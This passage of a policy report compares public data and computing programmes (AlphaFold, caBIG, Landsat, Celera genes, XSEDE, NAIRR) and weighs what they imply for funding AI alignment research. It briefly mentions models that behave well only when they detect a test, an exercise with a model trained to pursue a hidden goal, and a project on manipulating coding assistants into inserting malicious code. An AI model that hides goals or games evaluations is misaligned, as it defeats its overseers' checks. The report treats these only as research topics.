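A prediction with 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% at the four distances scores 82.5, their average. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result. For a decade the winners scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 on them in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. The successor's median score across all proteins was 92.4.

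*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold searches public sequence databases for related proteins in other species. Amino acids that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold therefore relied on open genetic data as well as open structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the compute that PaLM needed. The data were the expensive part, because they took other researchers half a century of laboratory work to produce.

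AlphaFold probably could not have been built without the Protein Data Bank. The contribution of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, is less certain, because DeepMind could have tested its system on structures published after its training data ended. CASP did give newcomers a score to beat, and rivals believed the 2020 result because DeepMind had no way to see the answers. But the breakthrough came 26 years after the first contest and 49 years after the archive opened, and AI safety researchers may not have that long.

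### caBIG, a costly failure

In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute began the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG) to help researchers and doctors share data. Its principles sound much like those of the successful projects. Data and software would be open to the whole cancer research community, and each institution would keep control of its own records. Staff first visited 49 of the 61 official cancer centres to ask what they needed. The most common answers were tools for managing clinical data and people to run those tools.

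Annual spending on caBIG grew from about $15 million in 2004 to more than $47 million in 2010, plus $87 million to $100 million of economic stimulus money. By then caBIG offered more than 70 software tools. A new director ordered a review, which included interviews with 59 people at 46 institutions. The resulting report, the National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011), found that the program had cost at least $350 million. Officials had recently put the cost at $200 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *How NCI's Plans for Software Giveaway Sank In Scientific and Legal Disputes* (2011).

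Most of the tools had very few users. The institute spent at least $50 million on software for managing clinical trials, competing with commercial products that already had 60% to 70% of the market in cancer centres. Of the fifteen centres that had helped to develop or adopt the software in 2004, only three were using it in 2011. Those that rejected it called it incomplete, too complicated or full of bugs. The gene activity database, caArray, cost $9.3 million, and most of the genome research groups the reviewers interviewed did not use it.

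The reviewers thought caBIG had based its goals on technology instead of scientific needs. caGrid, the network that linked the centres, cost $9.8 million and had more than 145 nodes, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had led to the new kinds of research tools its planners expected. The figures that managers used to show success may have greatly overstated real use. The programme had skipped the institute's usual scientific review, and at least $60 million went on overheads for outside contractors who managed it.

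Some parts of caBIG worked. It persuaded cancer centres to agree on common vocabularies for their data, and commercial software makers adopted them. Its most popular research tools came from universities and research institutes. GenePattern, for example, already had a following when caBIG put $1.8 million into it, and it received more praise than tools that cost several times as much.

The reviewers recommended an immediate halt to most software development. A year later, in *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy* (Proffitt, 2012), the interim director said caBIG was still operating, but the institute replaced it with a new programme that same year. Governments could make the same mistake in AI safety by commissioning their own software for testing models when researchers already have tools they like. Paying to maintain the existing tools would cost less and carry less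 risk.

### The trouble with studying successes

Public money and open data helped speed up work on weather, genomes and proteins, but they are not always enough to speed up a science. caBIG had both and did not produce similar progress.

Successes alone don't show how much a feature matters, because that also depends on how often failures share it. Suppose 30 of 100 public data programmes succeed, and all 30 have open data. If 56 of the 70 failures also have it, a programme with open data has a 35% chance of success (30 out of 86), hardly better than the 30% average. If only 14 of the failures have it, the chance is 68% (30 out of 44).

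Failures are also harder to study, because few organisations publish a frank account of their own. The failure of caBIG is well documented because a new director wanted to know how the money had been spent. Archives attract attention for what others later build with them, as happened with ERA5 and the Protein Data Bank, so those that produced nothing are rarely written about. Famous cases therefore make public data look like a safer investment than it is.

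One failure cannot correct this bias, but it weakens some explanations and suggests others. The successful projects collected facts that scientists already wanted, while caBIG mostly built software that its developers hoped scientists would want. This explanation comes from cases whose outcomes are known, so it will fit them better than it predicts new ones.

### How alignment research compares

Five features separate the successes from caBIG fairly well: an agreed target, data that can serve many questions, answers that are easy to check, low danger in release, and users already waiting. caBIG only partly had four of them. Everyone supported data sharing, but nobody defined what the software had to achieve. The common vocabularies were widely reusable, but most of the tools were not. Patient records raised privacy problems, and many intended users already had other software. caBIG lacked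 easy checking altogether, because there was no easy way to tell whether a tool was speeding up cancer research.

Alignment research scores "partly" here because researchers agree on only parts of their target. Almost all want a model to refuse to help make a pathogen, for example. But they have no accepted measure of whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, who may themselves want different things. The company behind a companion chatbot may want long conversations, while a lonely user would be better off meeting friends.

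Resources for AI safety research are partly reusable. A temperature reading from 1950 is as useful now as it ever was, but a study of one AI model loses much of its value when developers replace the model. Some resources last longer, such as a collection of AI agents' activity logs. One team could use the logs to study deception and another to study accidental file deletion, and some of those problems will recur in later models.

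AI safety research differs most from these cases in how hard its results are to check. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days, and CASP's assessors can compare predicted protein structures with laboratory results. Software can easily count a model's refusals, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get the same score as one that always behaves well. Anthropic tried something closer to CASP in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The organisers knew the answer only because they had planted the fault, and a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find. AI safety therefore scores "no" on ease of checking, because the most important failures are the hardest to check for.

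The danger in releasing alignment data depends on the data. A report that an agent deleted the wrong files is safe to publish once the company's name is removed. A collection of prompts that defeat models' safeguards is useful to criminals as well as researchers. Methods for making models follow instructions better can also make them more capable.

Alignment research scores "yes" for having users waiting. University groups and government testers already run experiments on AI models, and those who ask for GPU-hours mostly know what they would do with them. caBIG is a reason for caution, because the cancer centres had also asked for clinical data tools, and most then chose tools from other suppliers. A government can reduce that risk by letting a few teams try a resource before it pays for the full version.

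| Feature | Weather data | Human genome | Protein structures | caBIG | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Data reusable for many questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Cheap checking of answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low danger in release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Users already waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

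## Natural experiments on access to data and computing

Economists have found several natural experiments on access to data, materials and computing. None concerns AI safety, but they are better than any success story for estimating how much extra research follows when a resource becomes cheaper or more plentiful, because a success story doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. For example, we can't observe how research in the 1990s would have gone if the Protein Data Bank had been closed.

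Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a government opens a data archive to universities in the north of a country but not to those in the south.

| | Papers the year before | Papers the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (archive open) | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| South (archive closed) | 80 | 100 | +20 |

Northern universities published 50 more papers after they gained access to the archive. Southern universities, which had no access, published 20 more over the same period, perhaps because research budgets rose everywhere. Subtracting the southern increase from the northern one gives an estimated effect of 30 papers, rather than the 50 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

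The comparison assumes that the two regions would have grown alike without the archive, even if they started at different levels. "Alike" is open to interpretation, but one reading is growth by the same percentage. If rising budgets add a quarter to output everywhere, the north would have grown from 100 papers to 125 without the archive, and the archive's effect is 25. Researchers usually check earlier years, because the comparison would be misleading if the north was already growing faster.

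That check misses some errors. Northern scientists may pass data to friends in the south, which would raise the southern count and make the archive look less useful than it is. They may also drop other projects to work on the archive, in which case the country gains fewer than 30 papers.

### Landsat images

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have recorded images of the Earth's surface since 1972. Researchers use the images to measure changes such as deforestation and the growth of cities. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images with one another.

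Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, measured how cheaper Landsat images affected research. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many clear images and others with few. Cheaper images should help research more on places that have many of them, so the researchers divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles square and compared blocks above and below the median number of good images, before and after 1995. They counted about 24,000 papers that mentioned Landsat up to 2005 and used software to identify the places each paper studied.

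Relative to the other blocks, papers per year about the well-imaged blocks rose by a factor of three, highly cited papers rose by a factor of six, and the chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. The last increase is the smallest but probably the most reliable estimate. Highly cited papers were rare, averaging 0.0019 per block per year, or about one per block every 500 years.

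The researchers tested several other explanations. Chinese science was growing quickly in the 1990s, but the result held when they excluded Chinese locations. It also held when they compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences, which suggests that the growth was not just due to rising interest in environmental research.

The price cut and the new right to share data both came in 1995, so the study could not separate their effects. A typical project needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it. If three laboratories shared one set, the cost fell to $5,000 each. Sharing may therefore have mattered more than the discount, but the study does not show whether a government should choose cheap data or data that users can copy. It also measures the gain in clear places relative to cloudy ones, so some of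 that gain may come from scientists who switched from studying cloudy places to clear ones.

Poorer institutions gained the most. After 1995, output grew faster at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and faster in lower-income countries than in rich ones. Newcomers to Landsat were the first to study 3,982 places with it, compared with 1,965 for established users. They also studied new subjects. Researchers in China, for example, used the images to track a freshwater snail that spreads the disease schistosomiasis. The results on new places and subjects are descriptive, because Nagaraj and colleagues did not base them on the comparison between well-imaged and poorly imaged blocks.

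In 2008 the US Geological Survey made the whole archive free online. Users had never bought more than about 25,000 images in a year, but they were soon downloading more than a million. This jump, which supporters of open data often quote, is weaker evidence than the smaller change of 1995. When images are free, a user may download a hundred and look at three, so downloads can rise much faster than the amount of research.

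Papers based on Landsat also multiplied after 2008. But everyone gained free access on the same day, so there was no group without it for comparison, and computers and image-processing software were getting cheaper in the same years. The download figures therefore can't show how much the free release helped. It probably did help, since Nagaraj and colleagues found that other changes in access, in 1999 and 2001, also had effects.

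### Genes that a company controlled for two years

The Human Genome Project aimed to release its data within a day of producing them, but its commercial rival, Celera, did not. In 2001 Celera published a draft genome that included 1,682 genes the public laboratories had not yet sequenced. Until they did, in 2002 or 2003, Celera controlled the data by contract. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass them on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

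Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed these genes to 2009. By then each Celera gene had on average 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap came from differences between the genes rather than from the contract. Some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers to 0.33.

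She then made two comparisons that address the problem more directly. One used a form of difference-in-differences to follow each gene over time. When Celera's control of a gene ended, papers on it rose by about 0.11 a year, a large increase for genes that averaged 0.24. The other compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the year was close to random. The later group caught up in papers per year, but scientists continued to know less about it. The data fit a simple account in which a one-year restriction means that one year of research is permanently lost.

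Williams estimated the overall loss at 20% to 30% of later research and products. She added that scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case medicine as a whole lost less. Competition from Celera may also have pushed the public project to finish sooner, which would have let research on every gene start earlier.

A later study of gene patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams 2019), appears to contradict this result. It found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or products. The study compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make getting a patent partly a matter of luck. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a study without these precautions could easily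 have concluded that patents encourage research.

The two findings are compatible because patents and contracts restrict different things. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams 2017), a review of the field, notes that the patent office disclosed both the accepted and the rejected applications. So anyone could read about all the genes in the patent study, and the genes differed only in whether they were patented. Celera's contracts restricted the data itself. The terms seem to have deterred even people who were allowed to use the data. One scientist told Williams she was not sure she could share it with her own graduate students.

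AI developers that let outside researchers study their models under contract resemble Celera more than a patent holder. If the comparison holds, a ban on sharing safety test results could do more damage than a patent on the testing method. Governments that publish test sets or incident reports could avoid this problem with a short licence that clearly lists what users may do.

### Mice and cell collections

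Mice with altered genes are a standard tool for studying diseases such as cancer and diabetes. The chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two important kinds, the OncoMouse, which readily develops tumours, and Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can switch genes on in chosen types of cell. Lecture slides from the Collège de France describe DuPont's licences as strict, with a claim on income from later discoveries, even for academic users. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made these mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. Terms for other engineered mice did not change, so those mice could serve as the comparison group.

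*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked the mice to specific papers and tracked the research that followed. Research using the affected mice increased, mainly because scientists tried a wider range of questions. Williams cites an early draft's estimate that citations rose 20% to 40%, close to her own estimate for genes. The published version also reports that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new mice.

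The finding on new mice is relevant to Arrow's dilemma, in which free sharing removes the reward for making something worth sharing. Free sharing does not seem to have deterred mouse geneticists, perhaps because their careers depend more on papers than on royalties. A company that sells safety tests might react differently. Academics had complained about not getting the mice that the agreements covered, so interest in those mice may already have been rising.

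Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied another kind of shared material, the cells and microbes held in biological resource centres. These centres store samples, check their identity and send them to laboratories for a fee. Some samples reached the centres years after the papers that first described them, often for reasons unrelated to their scientific value, so Furman and Stern could compare citations to a paper before and after its material became easy to get. Nagaraj and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that open access to such materials led more researchers to use them, though later work found that researchers may also need experience and money to produce papers with them.

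A resource centre also checks its materials, whereas a laboratory that borrows cells from a colleague may not receive what it expects. Some of the effect may therefore come from checking rather than access. A public test set that nobody has checked for wrong answers would provide only access.

### Supercomputer time

A scientist either has a dataset or does not, but can have more or less supercomputer time. Studies of Landsat or Celera are therefore little help in estimating how much more research a government gets by doubling a computing allocation.

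The best evidence on that question comes from XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported with $257 million until 2022. In the working paper *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) studied 711 projects that began between 2015 and 2022. Most were in universities, and the most common fields were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering. The average project produced 6.4 papers.

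XSEDE handed out time in two steps. First, a committee of about 60 scientists judged how much each project needed, without knowing how much time was free. Demand exceeded supply, so staff then cut the awards with a formula:

award = (1 − G) × (N + F × O) × size factor

N is the part of the need that matches the project's NSF funding, and O is the rest, which F reduces. The size factor reduces large awards more than small ones. The staff set G, a general cut, at whatever level made the awards fit the machines' capacity.

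For illustration, suppose a project needs a million hours, NSF supplies 60% of its funding, F is 0.8, and the size factor is 0.95. The project receives about 787,000 hours in a quiet quarter, when G is 0.1, and about 612,000 in a busy quarter, when G is 0.3. The project is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much other people requested.

Boudou and McKeon used these accidents to compare projects in the same field that started in the same year, allowing for how much each needed and how much of its funding came from NSF. The share of a project's need that was met had no clear relation to the lead researcher's seniority, university or earlier publications, as one would expect if the cuts were close to random.

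#### Did 10% more compute produce 15% more papers?

The study reports that a 10% larger allocation led to 15% more papers. A more than proportional effect would be surprising as an average over hundreds of projects, since most teams short of computing time can drop their least useful runs first. It is possible in principle, because a simulation that needs 1,000 hours may yield nothing after 900, and the study notes that researchers often cannot split a large simulation between machines.

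The 15% is higher than the paper's estimate implies. The natural logarithm of papers rose by 0.902 as a project's allocation went from 0 to 100% of what it needed, so an increase of ten percentage points multiplies papers by e^0.0902, or about 1.09. The published figure seems to come from calculating the effect of the whole range (e^0.902 − 1 = 146%) and dividing by ten. An increase of ten percentage points is also more than a 10% increase in compute. For example, a project that goes from 85% to 95% of its need receives 12% more compute.

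| Basis | Extra compute | Extra papers |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' headline | 10% | 15% |
| Their main estimate, from 85% to 95% of need | 12% | 9% |
| Their alternative estimate, using hours instead of shares | 10% | 6% |

The alternative estimate, an elasticity of 0.61, is the most useful for policy. It means that papers grow in proportion to compute^0.61, so doubling compute yields 53% more papers, compared with 23% in the Cobb–Douglas example with an exponent of 0.3. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.97, so doubling compute might yield between 19% and 96% more papers.

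A figure as high as 0.61 makes sense for these researchers. They all had a project ready, and a committee had agreed that each project needed at least about as much computing time as it received, so compute was almost by definition the bottleneck. The study has no data on projects that received more than the committee thought they needed, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.61 to a twentyfold expansion like the one Britain plans.

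#### Extra papers or extra thanks?

Boudou and McKeon counted papers that acknowledged XSEDE, plus some that researchers had reported to the network. This count would miss any papers that a team with less XSEDE time produced on a university cluster instead, so some of the extra papers may be work that the team would have done anyway on other machines. Boudou and McKeon think switching machines was difficult because few universities had large enough ones. They contrast supercomputer time with cash grants from the National Institutes of Health, which had only a small effect on the number of papers in an earlier study, apparently because scientists who missed out found money elsewhere.

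AI safety researchers have more alternatives than XSEDE's users did. They can rent GPUs by the hour, apply to companies for free computing or work with smaller models. Where these alternatives are good, a public allocation should add less than the XSEDE figures imply.

Long-lived projects could also distort the estimate, which is based on all the computing time a project received, including renewals. New machines opened in 2021 and made XSEDE less crowded, so projects that lasted until then received a larger share of the time they needed in their final years. They also had more years to publish. Allowing for total need removes some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

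The sample also leaves out 230 projects with no recorded paper. If shortages caused some of them to fail completely, the true effect of compute is larger than the estimate. The share a project received had no clear link to its chance of appearing in the sample, which suggests that this bias is small.

#### Newer topics and fewer citations

Projects with more compute also studied less popular topics. When the share of compute a project received was ten percentage points higher, its average paper was on topics that other XSEDE researchers studied about 6% less, and it covered about 4% more concepts. These results suggest that scientists with spare computing time take on more unusual questions.

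The evidence that projects moved to newer topics is weaker. Boudou and McKeon found this shift only for the paper in each project with the newest topics. They put the effect of ten percentage points at about four years, but their coefficient implies about five months. The result is also barely significant, and it may partly reflect how many papers each project has, since the newest topics among ten papers will usually be newer than the newest among five.

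The same problem affects the result on citations. Average citations and journal quality did not change significantly. Only the least-cited paper in each project did worse, which is expected when a project has more papers, so this result does not show that extra compute produced worse science.

#### Weaker evidence on computing

Return-on-investment studies of XSEDE estimate what researchers would have paid for the same services elsewhere and divide that by what XSEDE cost. If a cloud company would have charged $200 million for computing that the government supplied for $100 million, the return is 2, even if the researchers discovered nothing with it. This ratio helps a government decide whether to buy machines or give researchers cash to rent them, but it doesn't measure whether science went faster.

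Other studies compare universities that have supercomputers with those that don't. Universities with supercomputers tend to publish more, but strong departments are also the ones that win grants to buy them. Researchers can control for size and budget, but less easily for ambition or for a physics department that was about to improve. XSEDE's formula avoids most of this problem because, in busy quarters, it cut the awards of strong and weak teams alike.

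### Paper counts and progress on alignment

These studies support the claim that easier access leads to more research. The estimates for genes and mice are both roughly 20% to 40%, and the Landsat effect was much larger. The supercomputer study provides less certain evidence for the same claim. But more papers don't necessarily lead to safer AI systems, and the gap between publishing papers and achieving practical benefits is probably greater in alignment than in genetics.

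Williams also counted diagnostic tests, so she could check whether papers led to something useful. About 70% of the genes that laboratories used in tests had more than ten papers, while almost all the other genes had ten or fewer. This is a good reason to treat the number of papers as a rough measure of progress in genetics. Nobody has shown a similar link between the number of papers on an alignment method and how well models behave.

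Counting papers also gives each one the same weight, even though a paper proving that a widely used safety method does not work might be worth more than twenty that refine it. The count makes no deduction for capability spillover. Evaluators could at least measure this spillover by checking how often capability research cites the papers that a public programme supported.

The evidence on variety may apply to alignment research better than the evidence on quantity. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed, so it is useful to try more of them. If each approach independently had a 5% chance of working, ten approaches would give a 40% chance that at least one works, and fifteen would give 54%. Real approaches often share assumptions, so the actual gain would be smaller. Open access brought newcomers and new questions to research using satellite images and mice. If it did the same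 in alignment, the resulting papers could be worth more than an equal number of extra papers on familiar methods.

A government could run a better experiment itself. If a compute programme for safety research received twice as many good applications as it could support, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. But the experiment might need many projects, because their output can vary widely. XSEDE projects produced an average of 6.4 papers, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If safety projects varied as much, a lottery would need about 830 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in papers. Adjusting for field and project size might cut that number by almost half. With 25 projects in each group, the lottery could reliably detect only an effect that more than doubled output.

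A less noisy measure would help more than a larger programme. Evaluators could give every team the same set of models with planted faults, as Anthropic did on a small scale in 2025, and count how many each team finds. This would test skill at finding faults, which is more closely related to safety than a publication list is, but it would miss theoretical work.

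## Records of national AI computing programmes

Several governments already provide computing to AI researchers. Their records show how much they supplied, who could use it and which subjects they favoured, but contain very little evidence on whether AI systems became safer. The most detailed records come from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States. NAIRR began in 2024 with safety research as its first priority, but its goals no longer include the word "safety". In its first months, it allocated government computing equal to about 3% of what one very large training run would use.

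### A $2.6 billion plan and a $35 million centre

In 2020 Congress asked for a plan to give researchers and students the computing and data that mostly belonged to rich companies and universities. The NAIRR Task Force, made up of twelve experts from government, universities and private organisations, spent 18 months on it. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and training, with a new $750 million round every two years to keep the equipment up to date. An independent operating body would need another $55 million to $65 million a year to run a website for applicants and support users, while other organisations ran the machines. Outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

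The National Science Foundation launched a pilot computing programme in January 2024, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The pilot relied on supercomputers that government agencies already funded and on donations from companies. By mid-2025 Congress had not fully authorised or funded the permanent version, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025).

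The pilot still grew quickly, from 35 projects in May 2024 to more than 800 by NSF's count in September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, but that covers "research teams and educators". University courses probably explain most of the difference. In March 2026 the NAIRR home page, archived by Longterm Wiki, listed 67 classroom awards and more than 670 research projects. The same ratio in September would add about 80 courses to the 800 projects.

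In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. The centre will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers of computing and data. Its budget averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of the task force's lowest figure for the operating body.

The centre will not add any computing capacity itself. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out funding for buying or running researchers' machines, for the centre's own research, and for competitions to choose new resources. The task force had also wanted to separate the operator from the machines, but it expected Congress to pay for the machines as well. New capacity will have to come from other programmes, such as a large NSF computing facility in Texas.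 NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months.

### How researchers get computing time

An applicant sends NAIRR a description of at most three pages. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers then assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a member from every supplier matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the machine or the amount of time. Applicants hear within three months and can usually start one to three weeks after that. They have up to a year to use the time and must make their results public.

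Reviewers look closely at how applicants calculate the computing time they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows new applicants a weak request and a strong one. The weak one asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cite earlier experiments that used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each, but do not explain how they got from those figures to the total. The strong request starts with a training run that took 500 GPU-hours, lists how many runs each task needs, and arrives at 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another kind of chip.

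This helps prevent waste, but it favours teams that have already run something similar, and those teams are more likely to have their own computing. NAIRR now offers small start-up awards of up to three months so that newcomers can measure what they need. Reviewers decide on these within two weeks.

Two of the rules matter more for safety research than for most other fields. The duty to publish suits a team that studies how models store facts, but not one that discovers an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. The second rule puts the companies that donate resources on the matching committee, and a team that wants to expose flaws in a donor's model may not want the donor to read its plans. The team can ask to keep its plans hidden from companies, but only if it requests government-funded resources alone, so it would have to give up the free model access that the donor offers.

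NAIRR's records will probably be less useful to economists than XSEDE's. XSEDE used a formula to cut the computing time that projects requested, which made the cuts close to random. NAIRR's committee uses its judgement, so a project that gets less time than it asked for may have been weaker.

### How safety lost first place

NSF announced in January 2024 that the NAIRR Pilot would initially support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with uses of AI in health care and the environment. The first call for proposals, open until 1 March according to Dillon (2024), put the safety theme ahead of the others. The NAIRR Pilot listed five aims under that theme, including testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. The fifth was to ensure that models are consistent with "societal values" and meet safety guarantees, which is close to alignment.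 The first criterion for reviewers was how well a proposal fit the theme.

The first 35 projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot covered much more than safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on the safety and security of language models, maps of damaged permafrost, a model for aquatic science and the identification of farm pests. In one clear safety project, a team at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, wanted to make models that interpret images and text safe enough for uses such as self-driving cars. Reviewers had approved 50 projects, but NSF's director said there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource pilot*.

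Safety became less prominent in the next call, two months after the first one closed. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page *NAIRR Program* lists 13 focus areas for that call, including "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By that September, NAIRR had cut the list to six areas, one of which combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery.

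| Document | Place of safety |
|---|---|
| Task force plan, January 2023 | "Trustworthy AI" is the last of four goals |
| First call, early 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the main theme |
| Second call, May 2024 | AI safety, with reliability, security and privacy, is one of 13 focus areas |
| Revised focus areas, September 2025 | "Interpretability, security and trust" is half of one of six areas |
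| Operations centre, September 2026 | "Interpretability, security and trust" is the last of four goals |

The new wording helps interpretability researchers by naming their field, which the May 2024 list did not. Researchers who study whether models deceive their testers now have to present their work as security or trust research. A team that builds a public test set could apply under another of the six areas, which covers open-source tools and datasets. But reviewers still score proposals on their fit with the focus areas, and most of the list now concerns scientific discovery, automation and training people to use AI. A safety project that would have matched the main theme in early 2024 now has to compete with proposals on all of these topics.

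### The size of NAIRR

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, calculated that the government machines in the pilot had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. That is as fast as about 5,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. By some estimates, Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s.

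The machines also had other users, so CSET multiplied the speed of each by the hours it had set aside for NAIRR. The total came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Running flat out, the whole pool could have done that much work in ten days:

(3.2 × 10^24) / (3.77 × 10^18) ≈ 850,000 seconds ≈ 9.8 days

A training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which Biden's order required developers to report a run, would use about 31 times as much. CSET's total leaves out donations from companies and the 750,000 of the pilot's 3.3 million hours that were not tied to a particular machine. But it also assumes that every chip runs at its maximum speed, which rarely happens.

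Summit, an old supercomputer in Tennessee, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close in October 2024. It was hard for a small team to use, because only applicants who needed at least a fifth of the machine were eligible. Without Summit, the remaining capacity was equivalent to about 625 H100s.

The 2026 capacity has to be estimated from a list of machines. The January 2026 inventory in Dahan and colleagues' guide includes 1,360 government-funded H100-class chips at five sites. At CSET's rate, these provide about 1 exaFLOPS, and older Nvidia chips add roughly 0.4. The pool was therefore about three times as large as the original pool would be without Summit, but well under half the size of the original with Summit included. These figures cover whole machines, and NAIRR gets only part of each.

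| Pool of chips | Speed (exaFLOPS) | Time for 10^26 operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR machines, 2024 | 3.8 | 10 months |
| The same without Summit | 0.5 | 6.7 years |
| NAIRR machines, January 2026 | 1.4 | 2.2 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 4.1 | 9 months |

Donations can be large compared with the computing allocated on government machines. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NAIRR one million GPU-hours on H100s, according to NSF. At CSET's rate that is 2.7 × 10^24 operations, or 85% of the computing the pilot had allocated on government machines by mid-2024. But donations are less dependable. Nvidia had pledged $24 million of computing on its cloud service, but by September 2025 NAIRR listed that service as "on pause", along with those of Amazon and Google, and all three were still paused in January 2026.

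NAIRR is far too small to train frontier models, but much safety research doesn't require training them. Voltage Park's million hours would cover 2,000 runs as long as the one in the strong example above, enough for many university teams to retrain small open-weight models and test what changed. They would not help a team whose question arises only in the largest models.

### How much of NAIRR goes to safety research?

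Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of NAIRR projects that concern safety. NSF's totals do not separate projects by subject. NAIRR publishes a list of awards with titles and summaries, so an evaluator could count the safety projects, but the result would depend on how the evaluator defined safety.

A reasonable rule would include a project if one of its main aims is to prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, explain how models work internally, or test them for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. It would exclude projects that only measure a model's accuracy at a useful task, such as spotting tumours. Projects on data privacy would count only if the AI system itself might leak the data.

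NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which count as AI safety research. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The other three cover identifying farm pests, planning treatment for cervical cancer and testing whether AI can untie knots.

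NSF chose these five projects to show the programme at its best, and probably for variety, so two out of five does not mean that 40% of NAIRR goes to safety. Even if NSF had picked them at random, two out of five would be consistent with any share from about 5% to 85%. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*, which lists projects supported by IBM and its partners, has the same problem. It includes a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both text and images, alongside others on memory and efficiency.

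A proper estimate would take little work. If the true share is near 20%, a random sample of about 190 of the 800 projects would measure it to within five percentage points. Two people should classify the summaries separately, since many projects are borderline. They should also count GPU-hours, because 20 small interpretability projects may use less computing than one large climate model.

The donations provide one more clue. On NSF's list of partners, OpenAI offers up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, testing and the effects of AI on society. IBM offers test sets for safety. Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, instead offered its model to ten researchers working on climate change. The pledges with a stated dollar value add up to about $57 million, so OpenAI's credits make up less than 2% of them. The rest is not closed to safety researchers, but they have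 to compete for it with everyone else. (Gifts from AI companies may also influence what researchers study, which is a separate problem.)

### Programmes in Britain, California, Europe and Canada

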